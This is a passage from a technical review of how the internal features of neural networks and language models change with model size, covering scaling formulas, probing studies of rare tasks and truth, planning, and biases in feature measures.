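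The simplest explanation is that larger models learn the same features from fewer examples, so that smaller ones would catch up eventually. Huang and colleagues argue against this as a full explanation from the usual formula for the loss of a model with $S$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves $A/S^\alpha$, so whether a smaller model can match a larger one depends on the gap in size. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, a large model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation has two equal terms, which put its loss $2A/S^\alpha$ above $L_0$. A smaller model with unlimited data can match that loss if it has at least $2^{-1/\alpha}$ times as many parameters. This is about 14 per cent when $\alpha = 0.35$, the value Liu and colleagues cite for the Chinchilla language models.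 By this estimate, a model a fifth of the size could catch up, but one a tenth of the size could not. However, the formula describes only total loss, and a smaller model could match the larger model's loss while having different features.

### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts agree that a wider network should score higher on a rare feature. They differ on what would happen to a narrow network that lacks the feature if the training changed:

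| Account | Much longer training | Training on the rare task alone | Same examples in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between tasks | Still lacks it | Learns it, if the task fits | Learns less |
| Separate skills | Still lacks it | Learns it, if the task fits | Little difference |
| Superposition | Has it, with interference | Has it, with less interference | No clear prediction |
| Lucky neurons | May learn it | Depends on the random start | No clear prediction |
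| Faster learning | Learns it | Learns it | No clear prediction |

Bursts are the best way to distinguish competition from separate skills, because only under competition would common tasks erase what a network has learned about a rare one. Repeating training from several random starts would help identify lucky neurons. If some narrow networks learn the feature and keep it, a lack of room can't have stopped the others.

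Superposition is the hardest explanation to rule out, because interference can lower the score of Huang and colleagues' linear regression even if a network encodes the order of the tokens. A nonlinear probe would help to decide, as would interchange interventions on narrow networks that get at least some held-out pairs right.

Huang and colleagues say their account complements explanations based on what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses data. Explaining a single feature may well require more than one of these accounts, because a wide network can be more likely both to contain a neuron that starts learning a rare feature and to keep that feature until the next example of it arrives.

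## What has been measured across model sizes

Researchers can study how task features change with model size in two ways. They can train several models that differ only in size, which gives them control over the data but is expensive, so the models stay fairly small and the tasks artificial. Or they can probe models that companies have already released in several sizes. These models can be much larger, and researchers can look in them for more natural features, such as whether a statement is true. But a company's small and large models may also differ in their data or the length of their training, and outsiders rarely know how often a task appeared in the training text. A difference between two released models may therefore have causes other than size.

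### Rare tasks in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues trained their five OLMo models, from 4M to 4B parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text in about 50,000 batches. Each injected example was three tokens and an end-of-document marker, which replaced the first four tokens of a training sequence. To measure the effect of task frequency, they compared runs that differed only in how often the task appeared, from 7.8 in a thousand to 2.4 in a hundred million.

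For the comparison task, a frequency of 2.4 in ten million means one example in each batch of 4.2 million tokens. The lower part of the range then looks like this:

| Frequency | Examples per batch | Examples in 50,000 batches | Average appearances of each training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 50,000 | 10 |
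| 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 5,000 | 1 |

In the bottom row, a model sees each of the 5,000 training pairs once on average. If the draws are random, it never sees about 37 per cent of them. (The top of the range is harder to convert. Huang and colleagues describe it as roughly a thousand examples per batch. In the addition task's batches of about a million tokens, that would be about one in a thousand, not 7.8.)

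Larger models learned the rare tasks much better than smaller ones did. They had a lower loss on the training pairs, which could be due to memorising, but they were also more accurate on pairs held out of training. On modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when the task was fairly frequent.

Huang and colleagues also compared the injected task with two natural tasks: continuing the phrase "it has increased from [number] to" and adding two numbers below 100. The models learned all three tasks in order of frequency. This makes it more plausible that the results apply to ordinary tasks, although the frequencies given for the natural tasks are only lower bounds.

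### Learning faster and learning more

A small model may do worse than a large one at the end of training only because it learns more slowly. To check this, Huang and colleagues plotted the loss on the injected task against the loss on ordinary web text. If size only speeds up learning in general, small and large models should have the same task loss whenever they have the same loss on ordinary text.

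When the task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes followed nearly the same curve. Huang and colleagues conclude that in this range, size only improves sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from a given amount of data.

At one task example per batch, the smaller models' curves followed those of the larger models at first, then separated one after another and levelled off at different task losses. A larger model had a lower task loss than a smaller one that was equally good at ordinary text. So the claim that larger models learn things that smaller ones do not is supported mainly by results on the rarest tasks.

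The result also holds when the models have used the same amount of computation. The larger models still reached a lower task loss at one example per batch, although the 1B model had seen only 29 per cent as many tokens and task examples as the 300M model.

A loss that has levelled off can still fall later, as it does in grokking. The small linear networks are better evidence of a permanent limit than the OLMo runs, because much longer training didn't help them, while the OLMo runs weren't extended comparably.

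The learning rate could also account for part of the gap. Huang and colleagues used the same initial rate, 0.0003, for all five models, but small networks often learn best at a higher rate than large ones. Tuning the rate separately for each size would show whether the small models level off at the same point.

### Features by size and by frequency

The task features changed with model size in much the same way as accuracy. In the comparison task, the regression predicted the hidden order better from the hidden states of larger models. In the modular addition task, larger models had more Fourier modes. In both tasks, models that scored higher on these measures tended to be more accurate on the held-out pairs.

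Huang and colleagues compared model sizes with the comparison task at a frequency of 2.4 in a million, or ten examples per batch. Their own analysis found that, at this frequency, size only improves sample efficiency. Their result therefore shows that larger models learn the order of the tokens faster, and they write that larger models "clearly learn these task features faster". Elsewhere they write that larger models have more task features in their representations. This is true of models at the same point in training, but it doesn't show that the smaller models would never acquire the features.

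Feature scores were not compared across model sizes at one example per batch, where the smaller models' loss levelled off. If the smaller models' scores also levelled off there while the larger models' scores kept rising, the smaller models would probably lack part of the order permanently. For now, this has to be inferred from two results at different frequencies, the levelling off of the loss and the link between features and accuracy.

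For addition, they compared sizes at the highest frequency, 7.8 in a thousand. Some of the smaller models failed to grok even then, so a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation. But the count of Fourier modes is the weaker of the two measures, because it depends on the threshold and the number of layers.

Features also became easier to find at a fixed model size when the task was more frequent in the training data. In the 1B model, this was true of both token order and the Fourier modes. A feature score therefore depends on both the model and its training data, and a low score at one frequency doesn't mean that a model of that size lacks the capacity to represent the feature.

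Adding examples of a particular task may require much less extra computation than training a larger model to learn it. Increasing the number of comparison examples per batch from one to ten replaces another 36 of the batch's 4.2 million tokens, while going from the 300M model to the 1B model multiplies the training computation by 3.4. Huang and colleagues make the same suggestion, though they did not work out how much extra data would match a given increase in model size. Adding examples helps only with tasks that someone has thought of in advance.

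### Whether other text disturbs the task

Huang and colleagues used linear networks to test the theory that a narrow network forgets a rare task because training on common tasks overwrites it. They also looked for signs of this in the language models.

In one experiment, $N$ comparison examples were injected every $N$ batches, with $N$ set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the total number of examples stayed the same. The loss hardly changed with small gaps but was clearly worse with large ones. This result favours the explanation based on competition between tasks over the one based on separate skills. The larger models also learned more when 100 examples arrived every 100 batches.

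They then measured the gradients directly. A gradient $g$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the other way. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the task loss over all 10,000 pairs. The cosine similarity between the two is

$$\cos(g, g_r) = \frac{g^\top g_r}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Huang and colleagues computed it only for the neurons with the largest gradients in the first MLP layer, because that layer affected the answers most. They also split each batch's gradient into a part from the task examples and a part from all the other text.

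| Model | Whole batch and task, when examples arrive | Other text and task |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | Varies widely | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Close to 0 |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, the batch gradient pointed slightly but consistently towards the task whenever the batch contained task examples, and the rest of the text had almost no systematic effect along that direction. In the 20M model, the gradient's similarity to the task direction varied widely from batch to batch, and most of it came from text unrelated to the task. Huang and colleagues interpret this as interference in the small model and almost none in the large one.

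These figures are weaker evidence of forgetting than they may seem. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, a plain gradient step changes the task loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g^\top g_r$$

A positive cosine therefore means that the step lowers the task loss. Text that overwrote the task would have a negative cosine, but the average for the 20M model is +0.10. Huang and colleagues count any similarity between the other text and the task as interference, whether the cosine is positive or negative. The measurement shows that ordinary text moves the small model along the task direction much more than it moves the large one. The experiment with different gaps is better evidence that this movement is harmful.

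Part of the difference between the models could also come from geometry, since random directions overlap less in more dimensions. Each neuron in the first MLP layer has one input weight per coordinate of the hidden state, so it has 192 in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. If the researchers compared the same number of neurons in each model, chance similarities should be about 3.3 times smaller in the larger one. The observed spread is about 4.5 times smaller, so geometry could explain most of the narrowing, though not the small model's positive average. This would still be a real advantage of width, but it would also be present in an untrained model.

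Huang and colleagues describe their results as supporting evidence and list several things they did not test. They trained no language model larger than 4 billion parameters and did not study overtrained models, which see far more data than is efficient for their size. Although their smallest model was heavily overtrained, evidence is still mostly missing for large models with long training. They chose task frequencies close to those of tasks that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, and much rarer or more common tasks might behave differently. Their theory covers both the frequency and the complexity of a task, but they varied only frequency in the language models because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

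### Reading truth in released models

Studies of released models can cover a wider range of sizes. Wu and Wei compare their own probing study with five earlier ones. Three of the five covered several sizes of a model, and only one of those three covered more than one model family. None fitted a formula to small models and then tested it on a larger one.

Wu and Wei probed 20 base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models came from five families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on between 32 and a million labelled examples. One of the six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones. The statements covered 37 relations, such as where someone was born or who owned a company. They tested the probe on relations it had not been trained on, so it could not succeed just by learning which countries or employers tend to go with which names.

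Their measure is the probe's error, defined as 1 minus its AUROC, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. The main results come from a linear probe that reads every layer and scores every token. For Qwen2.5, a family of seven models, the error with a million labels fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. A power law fits these points well:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is 0.147 and $\alpha$ is 0.216. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the error by $2^{-0.216}$, or 0.86.

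The error falls slowly as models grow. Under this formula, halving it takes a model about 25 times as large. The fall is also steady, with no size at which the models suddenly begin to represent truth.

### The effect of the label budget

Probes on larger models also need fewer labels. Wu and Wei treat $E(N)$ as the floor that a probe approaches as it gets more labels, and they add a term for the distance it still has to go. With $D$ labels, the error is

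$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt N}$$

with $B$ about 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The fraction is 1 when there are no labels and approaches 0 as their number grows.

Take 1,000 labels. For the 0.5B model the floor is 0.17 and the fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 707), or 0.83. The predicted error is therefore 0.17 + 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.44, only slightly better than guessing. For the 72B model the floor is 0.058 and the fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 8,485), or 0.29, which gives a predicted error of 0.18. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

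| Labels | Error at 0.5B | Error at 72B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 labels, the gap between the models is more than twice as large as with a million. A researcher who had only 1,000 could conclude that the small model hardly represents truth, although more labels would remove most of its error. With 32 labels, the researcher could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the models hardly differ, because neither probe has learned much. The predicted gap is largest at around 2,000 labels, which is a fairly normal size for a probing dataset.

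The formula is approximate. It uses one value of $B$ for all seven model sizes, and its predictions differ from the measured errors by up to 0.115. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the probe's error fell halfway to its floor after 8,200 labels at 0.5B and after 240 at 72B. With these values, the predicted gap at 1,000 labels is 0.32 instead of 0.26. The measured gap at a million labels is 0.12, also slightly larger than in the table.

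The gap at 1,000 labels still reflects a real difference between the models. If a probe needs 34 times as many labels on one model as on another, the feature is harder to find in the first model, and code length is meant to capture this kind of difference. But a difference in the floor is a separate finding, and telling the two apart requires the full curve, because a score at a single number of labels mixes them.

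The best probe can also depend on the number of labels. Wu and Wei tried a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token. For the 7B model, it has 3,584 weights, compared with 100,352 for the probe that reads every layer. On the 32B model, the simpler probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the larger one was better with more. The simpler probe's error also fell faster as Qwen2.5 grew, with each doubling in model size multiplying it by 0.82 instead of 0.86.

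### Neighbouring sizes and different families

A smooth curve through seven models can hide large irregularities between neighbours. Wu and Wei give the number of labels that each Qwen2.5 model needed to reach an error of 0.20 on the truth task:

| Model size | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 310,000 |
| 1.5B | 11,000 |
| 3B | 3,100 |
| 7B | 6,200 |
| 14B | 2,100 |
| 32B | 4,700 |
| 72B | 480 |

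The 7B model needed twice as many labels as the 3B model, and the 32B model needed more than twice as many as the 14B. Both reversals also appear at an error of 0.15. A study that compared only the 3B and 7B models could have reported that truth is harder to read in larger models.

With a million labels, the trend is steadier, but two models are still too few to measure it. The exponent $\alpha$ ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 when fitted to pairs of neighbouring sizes. Doubling the model size would raise the error by 6 per cent at the lowest value and lower it by a third at the highest. When fitted to three neighbouring sizes, $\alpha$ was always positive, and it stabilised once the largest model in the fit was about ten times as large as the smallest.

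Differences between families are larger still. Wu and Wei's fitted constants give the following comparison, in which the last two columns are predictions for a model with exactly 8 billion parameters:

| Family | Sizes probed | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Error at 8B | Labels to get halfway to the floor at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
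| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |

By this estimate, truth is about as easy to read from an 8B Qwen3.5 model as from the 72B Qwen2.5 model, so model family can matter as much as a ninefold difference in size. A trend line fitted across several families could have almost any slope, depending on which families the large models came from.

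The slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are uncertain because they come from only two and three model sizes, respectively. Both are within the range that Wu and Wei found in similarly short stretches of Qwen2.5 sizes. The steeper slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are outside that range, so at least some of the differences between families are probably real.

The fitted error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of six tasks and five model families, but the strength of the trend varied, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.04 to 0.63. The trend was weakest for deciding whether a text violated a given policy, where the labels were probably also the least reliable.

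Wu and Wei also used the smaller models of a family to predict the error of the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. This is useful for planning a safety monitor, their intended use. It is less precise as a measure of what a model represents, since 0.02 is about a third of the 72B model's total error.

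Training also changes the error within a family. The error fell as OLMo-3 models went through pretraining, and it was lower at every size in the Qwen2.5 models that had been trained further to follow instructions. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their parameter count isn't well defined. In these tests, they behaved like ordinary models with a parameter count between the number used per token and the total, but closer to the total.

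### Representing truth and knowing facts

A probe can do better on a larger model because the model represents truth more clearly or because it has learned more facts. A model trained on no text about Bruce Darnell can't represent whether he served in the army, however well it represents truth in general. The statements come from a large database and many are obscure, so factual knowledge probably explains a good part of the trend.

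Another of Wu and Wei's tasks helps to separate the two. It tests for sycophancy, meaning here agreement with a user's false claim, and uses only facts on which the instruction-trained version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model had accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. The trend on these facts was steeper, with an $\alpha$ of 0.41, and the fitted error fell from about 0.15 at 0.5B to 0.02 at 72B. If knowledge were the whole explanation, the trend should have been much flatter.

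This would be strong evidence if the small model knew all of those facts, but it probably passed some of the truth pairs by luck. Only about an eighth of the pairs passed the filter, and a model that answered at random would pass a quarter of them. The sycophancy task also adds a conversation around each claim, which larger models may follow better. The result makes it unlikely that the number of known facts explains the whole trend, but it doesn't show how much of the trend remains between models with equal knowledge.

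Some of the answers can also be guessed from spelling. For example, one true statement gives Genichi Kawakami's given name as Gen'ichi, and the false version gives it as Angelo. A simple classifier that was given one statement at a time had an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, so a probe could do well on these even if the model had no information about the person. Given names are only one of the relations in the test set, but a larger model might well represent similarities in spelling more clearly, which would add to the apparent effect of size.

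All 59 models that Wu and Wei probed were at least partly trained, so their results don't include a random-weight baseline. Probe error falls during pretraining, which shows that training contributes to what the probe reads, but the earliest checkpoint came after 10,000 steps. A random-weight baseline at each size would show how much of the trend across sizes comes from wider hidden states and larger probes.

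### Planning a word ahead

Higher probe accuracy in larger models doesn't show that they use the feature more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* applies a stricter test to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Under this test, a model counts as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it.

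In English, the choice between "a" and "an" is a convenient place to look for planning. A model about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, so it must have chosen the word, or at least its first sound, before writing it. In the models that planned, the researchers found features that represented "accountant" and caused the model to write "an" instead of "a".

The ability to plan in simple tasks like this increased with model size. The models from 4B to 8B did less well but already had the beginnings of the mechanism, so a test of behaviour alone could have put the start of planning at a larger size than an examination of the hidden states did. There is no clear answer to whether these models "have" the feature, because its parts were present before they worked reliably.

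The trend was weaker on a harder task, completing rhyming couplets. The models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The researchers could induce some planning by steering models towards a particular word in ordinary prose, and this planning did increase with model size. So the large models had some ability to work towards a chosen word, but they rarely used it when writing couplets on their own.

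These results come from one family of released models, so they can't separate size from other differences in training.

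## What a difference in task features says about capability

Suppose that a larger model represents the order of some numbers more clearly than a smaller one. It doesn't follow that the larger model is better at comparing them, because a model can have a feature without performing the task, or perform the task without any feature that researchers can find. The four possible combinations support different conclusions:

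| | Model performs the task | Model fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| Feature found | The model may be using the feature | The model lacks another part of the solution, or the probe computed the feature itself |
| Feature not found | The model uses another method, or represents the feature in another form | The model may lack the feature, but could still learn it |

The OLMo models that learned the comparison task had a readable token order, and exchanging a token's value usually changed the answer as predicted. This is good evidence that they used the feature.

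A small model that has neither the feature nor the skill may still be large enough to learn the task. Huang and colleagues designed their linear networks so that even the narrow ones could learn each task separately. They see a parallel with language models, since later, more targeted training can teach a small model a task that it missed during pretraining.

### Features that appear before the skill

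A network can compute part of a solution well before its answers improve. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms: adding and multiplying binary numbers, taking a majority vote among groups of bits, finding the part of a list with the largest sum, choosing activities that don't overlap, and five problems about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. On six of them, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of training budgets, then dropped sharply.

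For each task, the researchers trained models of one size with different amounts of computation, then fitted linear probes for the intermediate results of the standard algorithm. These results included the carries in addition and multiplication, and the queue of points waiting to be visited in breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from the start. The researchers trained each probe on 10,000 examples that the network had not seen in training, and used the same probes on an untrained network as a baseline.

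Naidu and colleagues call a feature "quiet" if it becomes readable before the sharp drop in loss. The carries and the search queue were both quiet. In the arithmetic tasks, the carries became readable first at the early positions of the answer, while in breadth-first search the queue became readable first at the late positions. All the networks probed for a task had the same size, so differences in readability between them came from training. Two of the networks could have quite different feature scores but give equally bad answers.

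The loss may stay flat because having only some of the relevant bits doesn't help the network predict the answer. In binary addition, each bit of the answer depends on the two input bits in that column and the carry, and it is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1. If the inputs are random, a network that has the carry and one of the input bits can still only guess the answer. Naidu and colleagues similarly suggest that partial solutions barely reduce the loss because the tasks are all or nothing. In their addition networks, the next bit of the first number became readable only as the loss fell, which fits this explanation.

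Many quiet features also became unreadable again in networks with larger training budgets. Naidu and colleagues suggest that these networks may have switched to other representations, but did not investigate this. Whatever the cause, a network that adds perfectly can have a lower score for the carry than a network of the same size that can't add at all.

One test of whether trained networks used the features was to remove each feature with the smallest edit that left its probe undecided, and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

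| Task | Feature | Loss before removal | Loss after removal | Loss after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next input bit | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.030 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next input bit | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
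| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Removing the direction that a probe had found for the carry in 16-bit addition made the network's loss about 40 million times larger, mainly because the loss had been so close to zero. The loss rose to 0.031 nats per bit. Guessing every bit gives a loss of 0.69, so 0.031 is what a network would get if it guessed about one bit in 22 and knew the others. The network clearly used the direction, but it probably had other ways of getting the carry too, since it still did far better than guessing.

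Probes recovered the next input bit from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit networks. Removing it made no difference to the 16-bit network but made the 32-bit network slightly worse than guessing. The probes alone would not have revealed this difference, and a researcher who had tested only one network could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The addition networks in the table had already learned the task, so the results show that trained networks use the carry. The results don't show that the carry had any effect while the loss was flat, or that a network that represents the carry without using it will go on to learn addition.

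### Knowing more than the answers show

Fully trained language models can also have features that their answers don't reflect. In the number study by Yuchi and colleagues, the probes identified the larger number at least 93 per cent of the time, while five of the seven models answered correctly less than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the models hardly compared the numbers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always gave the second number, because the right answer came second in the one worked example they saw. When the researchers put the right answer first in the example, Llama-2 always gave the first number. It scored about 50 per cent because it copied the pattern of the example, so its score is very weak evidence that it couldn't compare the numbers. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models compared them perfectly.

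All the models did better when given up to five worked examples in which the right answer alternated between first and second position. The examples also corrected the preference for one position in Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2. Part of the gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' answers therefore reflected a capability that a better prompt could bring out. Even with the examples, the models were close to chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7 per cent.

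Whether the rest of the gap is hidden capability depends on whether the network or the probe compared the two sizes. Even if the probe made the comparison, the network had to work out the size of a number like 5.7 × 10² from its digits and exponent, so it did more than copy its input. If four of the models did make the comparison themselves, as Yuchi and colleagues infer, they lacked a reliable way to turn it into an answer.

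Yuchi and colleagues also tested whether improving the representation would improve the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. When the researchers also trained the hidden states to make the comparison easier for a linear probe to read, the average rose to 94.8 per cent. Mistral improved from 95.7 to 99.3 per cent, while Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. The extra training may have helped by improving the representation, but it also gave the network a second training signal from the same labels. The researchers acknowledge that they never changed the representations while a model was answering, so they did not directly test whether the models use them.

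The gap also exists in larger models. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero, 2025) studied five models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model directly for properties of optimisation problems, such as scheduling problems, and also probed its hidden states for the same properties. The hidden states contained information that the models could not reliably state. The gap was smaller in the larger models but did not disappear.

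If this pattern holds generally, a large model may give much better answers than a small one even though their readable features are similar. But the five models came from two families, and one family had special training in reasoning, so size may not be the only cause of the narrowing. Some of the properties may also be easy to compute from the problem text with a probe, as in the number study.

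### Performing the task without the expected feature

A model that performs a task without the expected feature may be using a different algorithm. Fourier modes are the expected features for modular addition, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) found that a network doing this task can rely on a small number of them. According to the same paper, they should not be expected in a network that picks the larger of two numbers, because that answer depends on order, not on a modular sum. If researchers looked for Fourier modes there and found none, it would be evidence that they had chosen the wrong feature, not that the network couldn't do the task.

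The network may also have the feature in a form that the probe can't read. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which is a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version, far too weak for real use, encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. This turns 3 into 27 and 5 into 26. Multiplying 27 by 26 and taking the remainder again gives 9, the encrypted form of 15. The calculation has multiplied 3 by 5 without 15 ever appearing in it.

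More powerful encryption schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. A system could therefore compute and use every feature of an algorithm without any of them being linearly readable. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such calculations are usually too slow to be practical, and that similar constraints may push neural networks towards simpler representations. They don't suggest that networks encrypt their features.

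In the comparison task, at least, a model that gets every pair right must contain information about the order, whatever algorithm it uses, because the correct answers together determine the order. If a probe can't find the order in such a model, either the model represents it in a form the probe can't detect or the researcher probed the wrong part of the model.

### Equal use, unequal scores

Even when two features are equally important to a network, one can take up much more of its hidden state. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to answer two separate yes/no questions about lists of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The network answered both questions perfectly on new examples.

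To measure how strongly the network represented each feature, they predicted the hidden state from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. If $h_i$ is the hidden state for example $i$ after subtracting the average, and $\hat h_i$ is the best linear prediction of it from the feature's value, the share of variance explained is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2}$$

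The easy feature explained more than half of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature only about 5 per cent. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden states along each feature's direction, they could flip either answer without changing the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. The network therefore used both features, and the hard one worked well despite explaining much less of the variance.

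The difference arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

Another reason is that a network can represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. It can compute the XOR of two bits as "at least one is 1, but not both", or as "only the first is 1, or only the second is". These methods produce different intermediate values, so the variance used to represent the XOR may be spread over several quantities. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its input bits, the gap disappeared.

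Features that were present in only 10 per cent of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were present in half. Part of this is simple arithmetic. If a yes/no feature moves the hidden state by a distance $d$ and is present in a share $p$ of the examples, it contributes a variance of

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

Even if the network represented both features with the same distance $d$, the rare feature would explain only 36 per cent as much variance as the common one ($0.09d^2$ compared with $0.25d^2$).

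Representations can also be biased towards features that are harder to learn. In image networks without residual connections, colour was the easiest feature to learn and explained the most variance. In networks with residual connections, which transformers also have, shape often explained more variance than colour, although it was harder to learn.

### How the bias enters a count

Any measure that depends on variance can miss features that a network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of the hidden states, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components.

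The regression for token order in the OLMo models uses the top 50 components, so it could miss the order in a model that represents it weakly. The larger models also learned token order sooner, which could give it more variance in them than in a smaller model that learned it later. But the smaller models were also less accurate, so these effects are unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores between sizes.

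The count of Fourier modes has the same weakness. Suppose a network depends on five frequencies, but one of them moves the hidden states five times as far as each of the others. Its variance is 25 times as large, so each of the other four has 1/29, or 0.034, of the total variance. The threshold for addition modulo 100 is 0.040, so the count is one instead of five.

The penalty on a linear probe can also lower its score more for features with less variance in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state contains two noiseless features, one with a variance of 0.5 and the other 0.05, and the labels for each have a variance of 1. With a ridge penalty of 0.05 times the number of examples, the probe's $R^2$ is 0.99 for the stronger feature and 0.75 for the weaker one. Choosing the penalty separately for each feature would remove this difference, because without noise the best penalty is close to zero.

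Sparse autoencoders also favour strong features, because they are trained to reproduce as much of the hidden state's variance as possible. The captured signal in Huang and colleagues' linear networks doesn't have this bias. It depends only on which directions the network keeps, so a feature counts fully even if the network represents it weakly. However, researchers can't compute the captured signal for a language model.

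### Predicting performance from features

In the OLMo runs, models with higher feature scores tended to be more accurate on new pairs. But both feature scores and accuracy rise with model size, the amount of training and the number of task examples, so they could be correlated even if the measured feature contributed little to the answers. A harder test is whether feature scores predict which of several similar models will do best.

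Lampinen and colleagues have some evidence on whether models that represent a feature more strongly are also more accurate on it. They studied transformers that classified strings of nested brackets by features such as nesting depth, and the models did not always learn the tasks perfectly. Across 32 runs with different random starts, the variance explained by a feature did not seem to be strongly correlated with accuracy on that feature. A researcher who picked the model with the stronger representation could therefore end up with the less accurate model.

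Probe accuracy was not a good predictor of the model's own accuracy in the number study either. The correlation between the two across the seven models is about 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Llama-2-7B had the second most accurate probe, but its own answers were close to chance.

Yuchi and colleagues did find a strong correlation when they used only the first three layers, where the probes were much less accurate. They suggest that early features are more useful because later layers can still use them. This is plausible, and it would mean that the best layer for reading a feature is not the best one for predicting performance. But with seven models and about 30 layers in each, some group of layers might correlate with accuracy by chance, so the result needs testing on other models.

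Quiet features might predict future performance. To test this, researchers would have to probe many networks while their loss was still flat and check which ones later learned the task. If the networks that failed to learn it had the same features early on, the features would not be much use for prediction.

### What a model learns next

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a feature when learning something new, instead of reading the feature from the hidden state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data.

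The researchers first specify the state that the model should have learned, such as the position of the discs on an Othello board. They invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that state, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each one, and compare its predictions for pairs of new inputs. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the predictions should agree, which R-IB measures. If the boards are different, the predictions should often differ across the tasks, which D-IB measures. Both measures are needed because a model that always gave the same answer would do perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB.

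In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Newton's laws determine these positions from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, but the transformer did not rely on these quantities when it learned new tasks. After fine-tuning on a small sample of gravitational forces, it predicted other forces badly. The researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions in each of five sets of solar systems, and found a different wrong formula each time. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model given the true state.

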